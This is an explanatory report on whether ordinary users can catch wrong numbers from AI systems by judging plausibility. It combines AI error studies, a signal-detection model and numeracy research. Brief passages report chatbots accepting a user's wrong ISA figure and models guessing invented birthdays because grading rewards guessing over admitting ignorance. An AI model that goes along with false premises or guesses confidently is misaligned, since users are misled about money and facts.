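# Can ordinary users catch wrong numbers from AI by judging whether they look plausible?

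## What a plausibility check is and which errors it can meet

People now get many of their numbers from AI systems, such as the price of a repair, the dose of a medicine, a tax allowance, or the time it takes to pay off a loan. A statement that gives such a quantity is a numerical claim. The person who receives it often has no practical way to redo the work behind it, but they can still do a plausibility check, which means judging whether the number could be right by comparing it with what they already know.

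For example, in *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that they had secretly programmed to add 120% to some answers. One question asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. A student who typed the subtraction correctly saw 114.

The student can accept 114 and enter it as the answer, judge whether it is plausible, or verify it by doing the subtraction on paper and finding 52. The number is implausible because hardly anyone lives to 114, and two years in the same century cannot be more than a hundred years apart. Verification gives the right answer but requires the work that the calculator is meant to save. A plausibility check takes a second or two but shows only whether the number could be right, so passing it is weak evidence that the number is correct. In an earlier round of the same research, the calculator added 15%, which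 made the grandmother 60. That is an ordinary age for a grandmother, so only doing the subtraction would have exposed the error.

LaCour and colleagues call the two kinds of check deliberate and automatic. In a deliberate check, a person first makes a rough estimate ("about fifty") and then compares the answer with it. Earlier studies that they cite found that students almost never do this. In an automatic check, the person notices the number without meaning to check it, because it conflicts with something they know. Most checking in daily life is presumably automatic, so a wrong number has to look very odd for people to notice it.

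### What a check draws on

People probably most often check a number by comparing it with a typical value they remember. A driver who buys petrol every week needs no arithmetic to doubt a chatbot's claim that filling a small car costs £600. The remembered value is more a rough range than an exact figure, and it goes out of date as prices change.

Checking a number against a hard limit is stricter and requires no experience of the particular thing. A share of a whole cannot exceed 100%, so a summary reporting that 130% of a town's residents voted is wrong, whatever the town. But people have to recognise that the limit applies. LaCour and colleagues had their calculator show 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9. Half of a number below one must also be below one, but a student may miss this error if they don't read the problem as "half of 0.9".

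A user who doesn't know the correct figure may still know a related one. Suppose a travel assistant gives the flight time from London to Rome as nine hours. Someone who has never flown to Rome but remembers that the flight to New York took about eight can tell that something is wrong.

Users often have to divide a large total into familiar amounts before they can judge it, though a very rough division is enough. Someone who pays for electricity by monthly direct debit and never looks at the yearly total may not know whether £18,000 a year is plausible for a household. But that is about £50 a day, and most people know that they do not use that much.

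A lay user, meaning someone without training in the subject of the question, can do all of this, but the error must be big enough to notice. We can measure its size by the error factor, which is the wrong answer divided by the right one. The error factor is about 2.2 for the grandmother of 114 and about 1.15 for the grandmother of 60. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

### Where wrong numbers come from

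AI systems produce wrong numbers for several quite different reasons, and the reason goes a long way towards settling whether the number looks odd.

A plausibility check is most likely to catch a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave five openly available language models simple word problems, then restated the quantities in an equivalent unit, so that 2 metres became 200 centimetres. Four of the models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy or none at all. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% correct to 69.9% on the same thousand problems, and 265 of its errors were off by an exact power of ten. Such an error is at least tenfold, which is large for a familiar quantity like the volume of a saucepan, but users may still miss it if the unit is unfamiliar. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted mistakes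 in the written reasoning of language models and let the models continue from there. GPT-4o mini built on a planted unit error and gave an answer of 9,600 seconds. Few people know offhand that this is two hours and forty minutes, so few could judge whether it was a sensible length of time.

Arithmetic errors are harder to classify because they come in all sizes, though many are tiny. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small language models 16,991 multiplications to do without tools. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong products missed the true value by only 1.1% on average. They favour the explanation that such models represent a number's rough size separately from its exact digits, so the digits can be wrong while the size is about right. If they are right, a plausibility check could easily miss these errors, because it judges little besides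 size. Models can also make plausible errors when adding small numbers. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a model that added eight small lengths and got 32 inches instead of 28.

Errors can be worse in longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two whole numbers of up to a hundred digits each, and traced most of the errors to two causes. In one, the model carries a 1 when it should not, or fails to carry it when it should, and the first wrong digit is off by one. In the other, the model misaligns the two numbers. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but if the second number is placed one column too far to the right, the answer begins 567900. A six-digit answer would then be about 16% too low and look plausible, while a seven-digit answer would be more than eight times the correct sum. Both kinds of error matter less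 in commercial products than these tests suggest, because those products often pass large calculations to a program that does them exactly. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

Occasionally a model's calculation gives a result that is far too large. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduces an answer by phi-2, a small, older model, to a question about a man who hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM. The first hour is free, the next costs $13, and each one after that costs twice as much. On a plain reading, the bill is $117. The model kept doubling past the end of the hire, made a slip in the last doubling, and arrived at $3,328. That is more than $500 an hour, the kind of implausible figure that a plausibility check is meant to catch.

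However, wrong numbers from AI often come from errors other than bad arithmetic. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra on mathematics problems, compared with 185 in understanding the problem and 230 in reasoning. Only four errors concerned the magnitude or order of numbers as such. When people ask about rules, rates or test results, the answer may involve no calculation, and the number goes wrong in other ways.

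One kind of error is a figure that is correct, but for the wrong thing. In a 2026 test of five chatbots by the British consumer organisation Which?, researchers asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, which fits American insurance. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, and a customer who declares too little may find the policy worthless. The same problem can arise with medical reference values. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, Google's search summaries gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the values depend on age, sex, ethnicity and medication. The British Liver Trust (2026) warned that people with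 serious liver disease could take their own result for normal and skip the follow-up appointment. Google has since changed the summaries for those searches.

Similarly, a figure can be wrong because it is out of date. On 10 March 2026 the savings journalist Matthew Jenkin asked the free version of ChatGPT where to put £25,000. Jenkin reports in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* that the answer put the limit on British deposit protection at £85,000. The limit had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. ChatGPT repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked again, and gave the new one only after he asked for its source. Every bank leaflet had given the old limit for years, so a saver who checked the answer against memory would very likely have found that it matched. In such a case, the check makes the user more confident in a wrong figure.

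Sometimes the wrong number comes from the user. In September 2025 Which? asked six AI tools 40 consumer questions, including how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free British savings or investment account, and the yearly allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. A plausibility check would not catch this error, because a reply that accepts the £25,000 figure looks right to a user who already believes it.

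The last cause is invention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They trace such answers to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, and all of them are plausible dates. Their theory also predicts a minimum rate for such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training, on that text, should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

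Invented sums of money can look just as plausible. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, further trained a small model on text in the style of financial reports. The original model put invented currency amounts into 5.4% of its summaries, and the retrained one into 82.5%. When the source text contained no amounts, the retrained versions added some in at least nine cases out of ten. They often used the same memorised phrase, "USD 3.3 billion", whatever the company. These were small models trained on a narrow range of text, so the percentages don't show how often commercial chatbots do this. But chatbots can make the same kind of error, inventing a figure that looks realistic, as 3.3 billion dollars does for a large company's revenue.

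A botched calculation can produce a number of any size, because nothing keeps the result within the range of real values. A number that a model has taken from text, or composed to resemble text, falls within the usual range for such numbers. Absurd values should therefore come mostly from wrong units, misplaced decimal points and large arithmetic errors. Outdated, misapplied and invented figures tend to be believable, as do wrong figures the user supplied and results with small arithmetic errors. The wording around a number may also make it more believable. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess chatbot answers in three rounds and found that, as the tasks grew denser, the assessors relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers. That study was about answers in general, and it does not show how much fluent prose affects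 whether people believe a number.

The size of an error doesn't determine whether it looks implausible either. The American look-back period in the insurance answer was between 4 and 30 times too short, a far bigger error than the one in the grandmother's age, but it looks unremarkable because hardly anybody knows how far back insurers typically look.

### Why it counts as a safety layer

Engineers use the term "layers of safety" for a series of imperfect barriers, each of which stops some of the errors the others miss. There are a few such layers against wrong numbers from an AI system. The developer tests the system before release. While composing an answer, the system may run a calculation in code or check its own reasoning. Finally, the person who reads the number may notice that it looks odd.

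This last barrier takes almost no effort and no expertise, so in principle it is present wherever somebody reads the answer before acting on it. It can also catch errors that the earlier barriers miss. *Fragile Thoughts* found that a planted arithmetic error often triggered a model's own checking, while a planted unit error frequently went unremarked. The result needs some caution, since many of the questions did not specify the unit of the answer and some models were largely unaffected, but a person has a fair chance of noticing a unit error. The companies openly rely on users to check answers. In reply to Which?, Google pointed to the reminders in its Gemini app to double-check information, and Microsoft said that it encourages people to verify what Copilot gives them. Many users, however, will only glance at the number.

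The user's plausibility check comes last, so no later check can catch what the user misses. Earlier safeguards also change the mix of errors that reach the user. If a developer fixes wildly wrong sums but not outdated allowances, the user sees fewer errors, but a larger share of them are believable.

Two rates describe how well a plausibility check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that people notice or reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that they reject. Both are necessary because a person who rejects every number has a perfect detection rate but gets no use out of the system.

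Detection depends partly on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. LaCour and colleagues measured it with an eight-question scale, mostly about health risks, and added twenty harder questions on topics such as fractions, proportions and estimation. A plausibility check may also need knowledge that these tests don't measure, such as what a hotel room costs.

Whether a user catches a wrong number also depends on attitude. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop looking for problems, when other evidence shows that the aid is wrong. Overreliance is the outcome in which a user accepts a wrong AI answer. It can happen without automation bias. The saver who had never heard of the £120,000 limit, for example, had no contrary evidence to ignore.

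Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not do or check unaided. The plausibility check is a simpler method of a similar kind. A person who has some feel for the quantity can use it to catch a mistake in work they could not reproduce.

The causes of these errors suggest that people should be best at catching slipped decimal points and worst at catching figures that were true last year. Only experiments can show which wrong numbers a plausibility check catches, how many it catches, and whether people question even a very unlikely number, such as a grandmother's age of 114.

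## Theory: how large an error must be before intuition can catch it

A user who judges whether a number is plausible compares it with their own guess, which may be vague and unspoken. Whether they notice a wrong answer depends on how far the answer is from the truth and how far off their guess is likely to be. A small model created for this report makes this exact. It uses round figures for illustration and has not been fitted to data on AI users.

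### The model

The model measures errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A number twice the true value is off by log 2, or about 0.3, and so is a number half the true value. A number ten times the true value is off by 1. Researchers who study guessing often use this scale. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* explains that people seem to think of numbers logarithmically, and that dividing each guess by the true value makes guesses about very different things comparable.

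Suppose a user's guesses, measured on a base-10 log scale, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of s. If s is 0.1, about two guesses in three fall within a factor of 1.26 of the truth, which might describe a regular shopper guessing the price of a loaf of bread. If s is 0.5, about two in three fall within a factor of 3.2, which might describe the same shopper guessing the price of a new roof. *Modeling dependent group judgments* makes a similar assumption to study how groups estimate. It assumes that judgments vary normally around the truth, with a spread that depends on both the difficulty of the question and the ability of the person, so the same user's s can differ from one quantity to another.

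The user rejects an answer that lies more than a distance c from their guess, so c is their tolerance. If the answer is right, they reject it only when their own guess is off by more than c in either direction. With Φ(z) standing for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, this gives:

false alarm rate = 2(1 − Φ(c/s))

If the answer is wrong by an error factor of k, the gap between answer and guess centres on log k instead of zero. The user rejects the answer if the gap is above c or below −c:

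detection rate = 1 − Φ((c − log k)/s) + Φ((−c − log k)/s)

The last term covers users whose guess is so far above the true value that even an inflated answer looks too low to them. The term is tiny unless the error is small.

Now let the user tolerate a gap of two standard deviations, so that c = 2s. The false alarm rate is then 2(1 − Φ(2)), or about 4.6%, for any quantity. For the familiar quantity, c is 0.2, and the detection rate for an answer twice too large is 1 − Φ((0.2 − 0.301)/0.1), or about 84%. The same calculation gives the other rates:

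| The answer is | Familiar quantity (s = 0.1): user rejects | Unfamiliar quantity (s = 0.5): user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| right | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 15% too large | 9% | 5% |
| twice too large | 84% | 9% |
| ten times too large | over 99.9% | 50% |
| a hundred times too large | over 99.9% | 98% |

How hard an error is to notice depends on its size relative to the user's uncertainty, log k divided by s. A 15% error in the price of bread is about as hard to notice as a quoted roof price that is twice the true one, because each error is about 0.6 of the user's standard deviation for that item.

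The user has an even chance of catching an error when log k is 2s, which is a factor of about 1.6 for the familiar quantity and 10 for the unfamiliar one. For a 95% chance, the error must be a factor of about 2.3 for the familiar quantity and 66 for the unfamiliar one. A modest loss of familiarity therefore greatly reduces the user's protection. For a quantity as obscure as the look-back period in travel insurance, someone whose guesses are typically off by a factor of ten (s = 1) would reject an answer 30 times too small only about 30% of the time.

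Smaller errors can also stand out if they push a number past a hard limit. If the true turnout is 65%, a figure of 130% is only double that, but it stands out because turnout can't exceed 100%.

### Knowing more and suspecting more

The model is a simple case of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people detect a faint signal in noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell wrong answers from right ones, from the criterion, how much evidence they need before they object. In the model, log k divided by s sets the sensitivity, and c is the criterion.

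A user can always catch more errors by lowering c. For the unfamiliar quantity, lowering it from two standard deviations to one raises the share of doubled answers they catch from 9% to 40%. But it also raises the share of right answers they reject from 4.6% to 32%, so a rejection is very weak evidence of an error. Only better knowledge of the quantity, meaning a smaller s, lets them catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. If an experiment reports only how many errors people caught, readers can't tell whether people became better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

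### How often a suspicion is right

How likely a suspicious-looking number is to be wrong also depends on how often the system is wrong in the first place, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the three quantities. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

chance that a suspicious answer is wrong = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Take the familiar quantity again and suppose that every wrong answer is twice too large, so that d is 84% and f is 4.6%. In 10,000 answers, the user would meet the following:

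| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance that a suspicious answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in ten | 840 | 414 | 67% |
| one in a hundred | 84 | 455 | 16% |
| one in a thousand | 8 | 460 | 2% |

The user checks equally well in all three rows. But with the most reliable system, they would get about 55 false alarms for every real error, because a surprising number would nearly always mean that their own guess was off. Even a perfectly rational user should therefore trust their suspicions less as a system improves.

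Verifying a number is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the effort of checking. A 2% chance that a dose is double what it should be easily justifies a phone call to a pharmacist, while a 2% chance that a mountain's height is wrong may not justify any checking.

In the table, suspicion is all or nothing, but the size of the clash matters too. A loaf of bread at ten times the normal price is ten standard deviations from the truth, and a guess would almost never be that far off by chance, so a user should take the clash seriously however good the system's record is. But real guesses go badly wrong more often than a normal distribution implies. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Crowd control* that the logarithms of people's guesses fit a Laplace distribution better, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. With the same standard deviation,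 a Laplace distribution puts 1.4% of guesses more than three standard deviations from the truth, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution.

A user who responds to a low error rate by raising their tolerance will miss more of the errors that remain. With a tolerance of three standard deviations instead of two, they catch only half of the doubled bread prices. People do something similar when they search images for rare objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell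 targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in how much evidence people demanded, so the average shift may be somewhat inflated.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. AI users seldom get feedback this quickly, so they may grow lax more slowly than people in these experiments. They may also miss errors for a less rational reason, which is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. All this research concerns things people look for in pictures, so applying it to numbers is an analogy.

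### What passing the check is worth

Bayes' rule also gives the chance that an answer is wrong after the user has found nothing odd about it. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, always by a factor of two. For the familiar quantity, passing the check lowers the chance of an error from 10% to just under 2%. For the unfamiliar quantity, it lowers the chance only to 9.6%, though the user may feel just as reassured.

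Even for a familiar quantity, a plausibility check catches mainly large errors. An answer that is 15% too large passes 91% of the time, so if every error were that size, an answer that passed would again have a 9.6% chance of being wrong.

When users know little about a quantity, they tend to rely on their opinion of the source. *When does source information help?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to rate a statement as true if it came from a competent source, and the effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or false ones. This is reasonable, since weak evidence should change a person's belief only slightly. But it means that users' own checks help least when they rely most on the AI system's reputation.

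### Noticing without trying

The model assumes that users compare every answer with a guess. Psychologists have studied whether readers routinely do anything like this, though mostly with statements that contain no numbers.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed an influential older theory that understanding a statement means first accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a separate effort. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, objected that Gilbert's experiments used invented facts that nobody could know anything about. They showed 32 students three-word statements, one word at a time, and asked only whether a particular word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, students took an average of 744 milliseconds to confirm it if the statement was true and 893 if it was false. The students evidently judged whether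 the statement was true even though the task didn't require it, and the falsehood made it harder to answer "yes" about the spelling.

Another of their experiments shows how much this depends on knowledge. Students studied statements marked as true or false, sometimes while also responding to a tone, and later had to recall which were which. For false statements on familiar matters, such as "soft soap is edible", they were right 83% of the time without the tone and 79% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For false statements on matters they were unsure about, accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. In the model's terms, people reject falsehoods with little effort only where s is small.

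Readers can react to prices in the same way, but their reaction depends on the surrounding wording. *Expecting the unexpected* describes an experiment in which people read that some socks had cost either $2 or $150. When the text had hinted at something unusual and included the word "actually", readers slowed down at the plausible $2 price rather than the absurd $150 one. The effect disappeared without "actually". An AI answer that introduces its figure as surprising might similarly weaken the user's reaction, though the experiment did not test this.

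Slowing down for a tenth of a second also doesn't mean that a reader will reject an answer. In the theory behind this research, a fast, passive process detects the inconsistency, and the reader may or may not then think about it. According to *Validation of illustrated texts*, how much readers slow down at an inconsistency is only weakly related to whether they can point it out afterwards. A user could therefore register that a number is odd and still act on it.

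Readers also automatically check a statement against their own beliefs, which may be false. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave people true and false claims on disputed subjects such as biofuels. Participants made more mistakes when judging false claims that fitted their views. In the spelling task, they were slower to answer "yes" after false claims that went against their views, but false claims that fitted their views caused no significant delay. Similarly, the saver who remembers the old £85,000 limit on deposit protection may not notice the error when a chatbot repeats it.

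### The Moses illusion

People also miss errors that contradict what they know well. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. In one experiment in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), 200 people answered 40 questions, half of which contained a false detail of this kind. The answer options always included one saying that the question could not be answered as written. Even on questions for which they later supplied the correct detail themselves, people missed the false one 52% of the time.

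In a further experiment, people who could earn up to €12 for right answers and lost money for wrong ones still fell for about 8.1 of 20 false questions, compared with 9.6 among people without this incentive. Carelessness therefore explains at most a small part of why people fall for such questions.

The more likely cause is that people accept a rough match between what they read and what they remember. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible, and the illusion vanished when researchers replaced Moses with Nixon. In the same way, people may miss a wrong number that is close to the right one but notice one of the wrong order of magnitude, much as the model predicts. However, the model attributes the miss to the user's uncertainty, while the Moses illusion shows that people can miss an error even when they are not at all uncertain.

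Trying harder to spot errors helps only a little. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) told some students to look for false details without answering the questions. These students caught 62% of the questions with false details, compared with 40% among students who also had to answer. But they also objected to 11% of the sound questions instead of 5%, and were not significantly better at telling the two kinds apart. Printing the crucial word in capitals made students slightly better at this but also more suspicious, and they still missed the false detail about a quarter of the time.

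These experiments hid the error in a background detail of a question. Someone who asks a chatbot for a price is focused on the number, so a wrong one should be easier to notice. The experiments more closely resemble cases where an answer mentions a wrong figure in passing, or where users include one in their own question, like the £25,000 ISA allowance.

### When there is no comparison, or a bad one

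People sometimes hardly take in a number at all. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman gave 300 people online news stories, some with mathematical errors, and several struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and the errors. People can also miss errors in work that AI agents do for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes wrong without any visible sign of failure, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects.

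The model can include such lapses. If a user compares only half of the answers with a guess, the catch rate and the false alarm rate both halve, so the user catches 42% of doubled bread prices instead of 84%. A suspicion is still as likely to be right as before. But if one answer in ten is wrong, about 6% of the answers that raise no suspicion are wrong, instead of 2%.

Users' guesses may also be off in a predictable direction, since people tend to underestimate large quantities. Jayles and colleagues asked 216 students 36 questions with large answers and found that the logarithm of the typical guess was about nine-tenths of the logarithm of the truth. On that pattern, the typical guess for a true value of one million is about 250,000. If s is 0.5 and c is 1, as for the unfamiliar quantity above, the user would reject 88% of answers ten times too large but only 12% of answers ten times too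 small. They would also reject 21% of correct answers for seeming too large.

### Guesses made after seeing the answer

The model assumes that the user's guess is independent of the AI's answer, but most users see the answer first. A number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel stop at either 10 or 65. They then judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and estimated the true share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

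In that experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced estimates 20 points apart, roughly a third of the gap. If an AI answer pulls the user's guess a third of the way towards itself on the logarithmic scale, the distance between guess and answer shrinks by a third, which has the same effect as raising the user's tolerance from two standard deviations to three. The user would then catch 50% of doubled bread prices instead of 84%, and 16% of tenfold errors in the price of a roof instead of 50%. They could catch even fewer if people trust a chatbot more than the wheel used in the experiment.

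Knowing about anchoring does not prevent it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, researchers first explained anchoring to people and asked them to resist it, but still found it on 14 of 18 questions. The unit a number is written in can also affect estimates. According to *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, people gave higher estimates after seeing "7,300 m" than after seeing "7.3 km".

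Anchoring may be weaker for the most obvious errors. In two studies with 184 people, Grau and Bohner (2014, *Anchoring Revisited*) asked whether the true value was higher or lower than an anchor. When people gave the expected answer, for example that the true value was below a high anchor, anchoring was weaker or even reversed. A user who immediately thinks "it must be less than that" would then be fairly safe from anchoring. Users who find the figure high but are not sure that it is too high would be most at risk.

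## How good the public's sense of number is

Several kinds of test show what people rely on when they guess a number, though surveys do not measure how widely those guesses vary. To judge whether a number is plausible, users need to understand numerals, including how much bigger a billion is than a million. They also need some idea of typical values for the quantity, and they have to bother to compare the answer with what they know. Researchers have tested people's understanding of numerals most thoroughly.

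### Numeracy among adults

The broadest evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs about once a decade. In the 2023 survey, adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took a numeracy test scored from 0 to 500. The shares in this table are averages from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, and the sample tasks come from its *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*.

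| Level (points) | Share of adults | A task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (under 176) | 8.6% | Add up the moving boxes needed for five rooms, with no number above ten |
| 1 (176–225) | 16.3% | Find the length of a three-day bike tour from the distance for each day |
| 2 (226–275) | 30.6% | Find the three largest kinds of spending in a budgeting app and put them in order |
| 3 (276–325) | 30.6% | Use a table of arrivals at a zoo's four gates to decide when extra staff would shorten the queues most |
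| 4 (326–375) | 12.2% | Work out how long an electric car takes to make up for its higher price through cheaper driving |
| 5 (376 or more) | 1.7% | Choose the graph that best shows how pilots' flying hours relate to their pay |

A quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in numeracy. According to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*, people at Level 1 can do basic sums with whole numbers or money but may struggle with tasks that take several steps. People below Level 1 can only add and subtract small numbers. The share of adults at Level 1 or below is 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile. In the United States it rose from 29% in 2017 to 34% in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics report *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024).

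Since AI answers usually come as text, poor reading skills matter too. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults, and 24% in England, score at Level 1 or below in literacy, numeracy or both. About 1.6 percentage points of the 31% are people, mostly immigrants, who did not know the test language well enough to take part. The OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds, and some of them may handle numbers well in their own language.

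A person's level doesn't strictly determine which tasks they can do. Someone with 200 points, in the middle of Level 1, would get about 67% of Level 1 tasks right, along with 26% of Level 2 tasks and 20% of Level 3 tasks.

People with low numeracy can still make some plausibility checks. The driver who was quoted £600 for a tank of petrol, for example, only had to notice that this was more than the usual price. Picking the biggest number in a set was among the easiest tasks in the 2023 survey. Checks that need a calculation are harder, even when the arithmetic is simple. The advertisement in the bike-tour task doesn't give a total, so people have to work out what to do with the distances. Likewise, someone who sees a yearly electricity cost of £18,000 has to think of dividing it by 365 without being prompted.

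### Short numeracy scales

Researchers rarely have time for such a long test in an experiment, so they use short scales. A common one is the expanded numeracy scale that Isaac Lipkus, Greg Samsa and Barbara Rimer published in 2001. Most of its eleven questions require converting between percentages, proportions and numbers of people, often for the risk of a disease. One asks how many people out of 10,000 will catch an infection if the chance is 0.0005 (the answer is 5). A person's score is the number of questions they get right.

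Someone who answers 50 has misplaced a decimal point and might well overlook the same slip in an AI answer. But the scale doesn't cover what things cost or how long they take, and it barely covers very large numbers. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, a study of government budgets, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) therefore added two questions about millions and billions.

### Where people put a million

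In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to mark where large numbers belong on a line. One line ran from 1 thousand at the left end to 1 billion at the right. A billion is a thousand millions, so 1 million belongs almost at the left end, about a thousandth of the way along.

About half of the participants spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put 1 million roughly in the middle, where 500 million belongs, and spaced the numbers evenly within each half. They treated "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" as equal steps. Accounts of the study differ slightly on how many people did this. The science magazine Nautilus, which interviewed Landy, gives about 35% and notes that the samples were fairly small. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016), which Landy co-wrote,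 reports that 40% consistently placed the numbers too far to the right.

Guay and colleagues used the same kind of line and started it at 1 thousand because, with zero at the left end, people could find the right place by dividing the number by a billion. The researchers wanted to measure the impression people form without calculating, which most plausibility checks also rely on.

A short calculation shows how large an error this habit could hide. Let the distance from 1 thousand to 1 million be one unit, and let the distances from 1 million to 1 billion and from 1 billion to 1 trillion be one unit each as well. Then 900 million lies at 1.90, and 50 billion, which is only a twentieth of the way from 1 billion to 1 trillion, lies at 2.05. The same method gives the other distances:

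| Right figure | AI answer | Error factor | Distance on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 750 million | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 900 million | 2 billion | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 900 million | 50 billion | 56 | 0.15 |
| 40 million | 400 million | 10 | 0.36 |
| 3 million | 3 billion | 1,000 | 1.00 |

If people with this habit judged answers by distance on the line, 50 billion would seem no further from 900 million than 750 million does. They would notice a tenfold error within the millions more easily than a 56-fold error that crosses into the billions. Swapping "million" for "billion" moves a number a whole unit along the line, but even that error looks much smaller than it is, because on the line from 1 thousand to 1 billion, these people put 1 billion only twice as far along as 1 million. In the model, a user with an s of 0.5 would almost always catch a thousandfold error but would usually miss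 a doubled number.

Nautilus reports the same pattern in the experiments. People compared 2 million and 800 million well, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing out all the zeros did not help.

Guay and colleagues also tested the habit with a five-foot piece of string. They told students that a billion bacteria would fit along it and asked them to colour the part that a million would cover. On average, the students coloured 9.74% of the string, about a hundred times the correct 0.1%. This average can be misleading, though, because it would be about the same if a fifth of the students coloured half of the string and everyone else got it right.

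People who made these mistakes also tended to judge real amounts differently. Before the exercise, 52 students had rated the impact of spending cuts described in news stories. Among those whose marks on the number line were off by more than a fifth of its length, 30% called a cut of about 5% "large" or "huge", compared with less than 10% of the more accurate students. Landy, Silbert and Goldin similarly found that people who put 1 million near the middle of the line had a more favorable view of policies that would achieve very little. People who misjudge numbers this way may accept an inflated figure, and may also think a correct one is too large.

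### Number words as categories

A follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar, 2017), found that number words affect almost everyone. Most or all participants, including the accurate ones, showed jumps in where they placed numbers on the line, or in how long they took, near the boundaries between thousands, millions and billions. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers that share a word. Inaccurate participants placed numbers too close to the middle of each category, as if every number in the millions were a typical one. Inaccurate participants might therefore also miss some errors that leave the word unchanged.

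A small conference study suggests the same. In *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019) asked people how many rubbish bins they would need to hold different numbers of marbles, from 20,000 to 4 billion. The answers differed between orders of magnitude but not between amounts within the same order. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 result, in which people spaced numbers well within each category. The tasks were very different, and the brief published summary gives no figures, so the 2013 result deserves more weight.

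Psychologists also disagree about what a misplaced mark on a number line means. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) found that adults misplaced quantities they normally place correctly when the numbers were written in unfamiliar formats. The errors may therefore come from reading the numeral rather than from a poor sense of size. *Money counts* describes another objection, that people work out positions with strategies such as comparing proportions, so their marks may not reveal any inner scale. These objections matter less for someone reading an AI answer than for theories of the mind, because a user who misreads "billion" will misjudge the answer whatever the cause.

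### Judging government budgets

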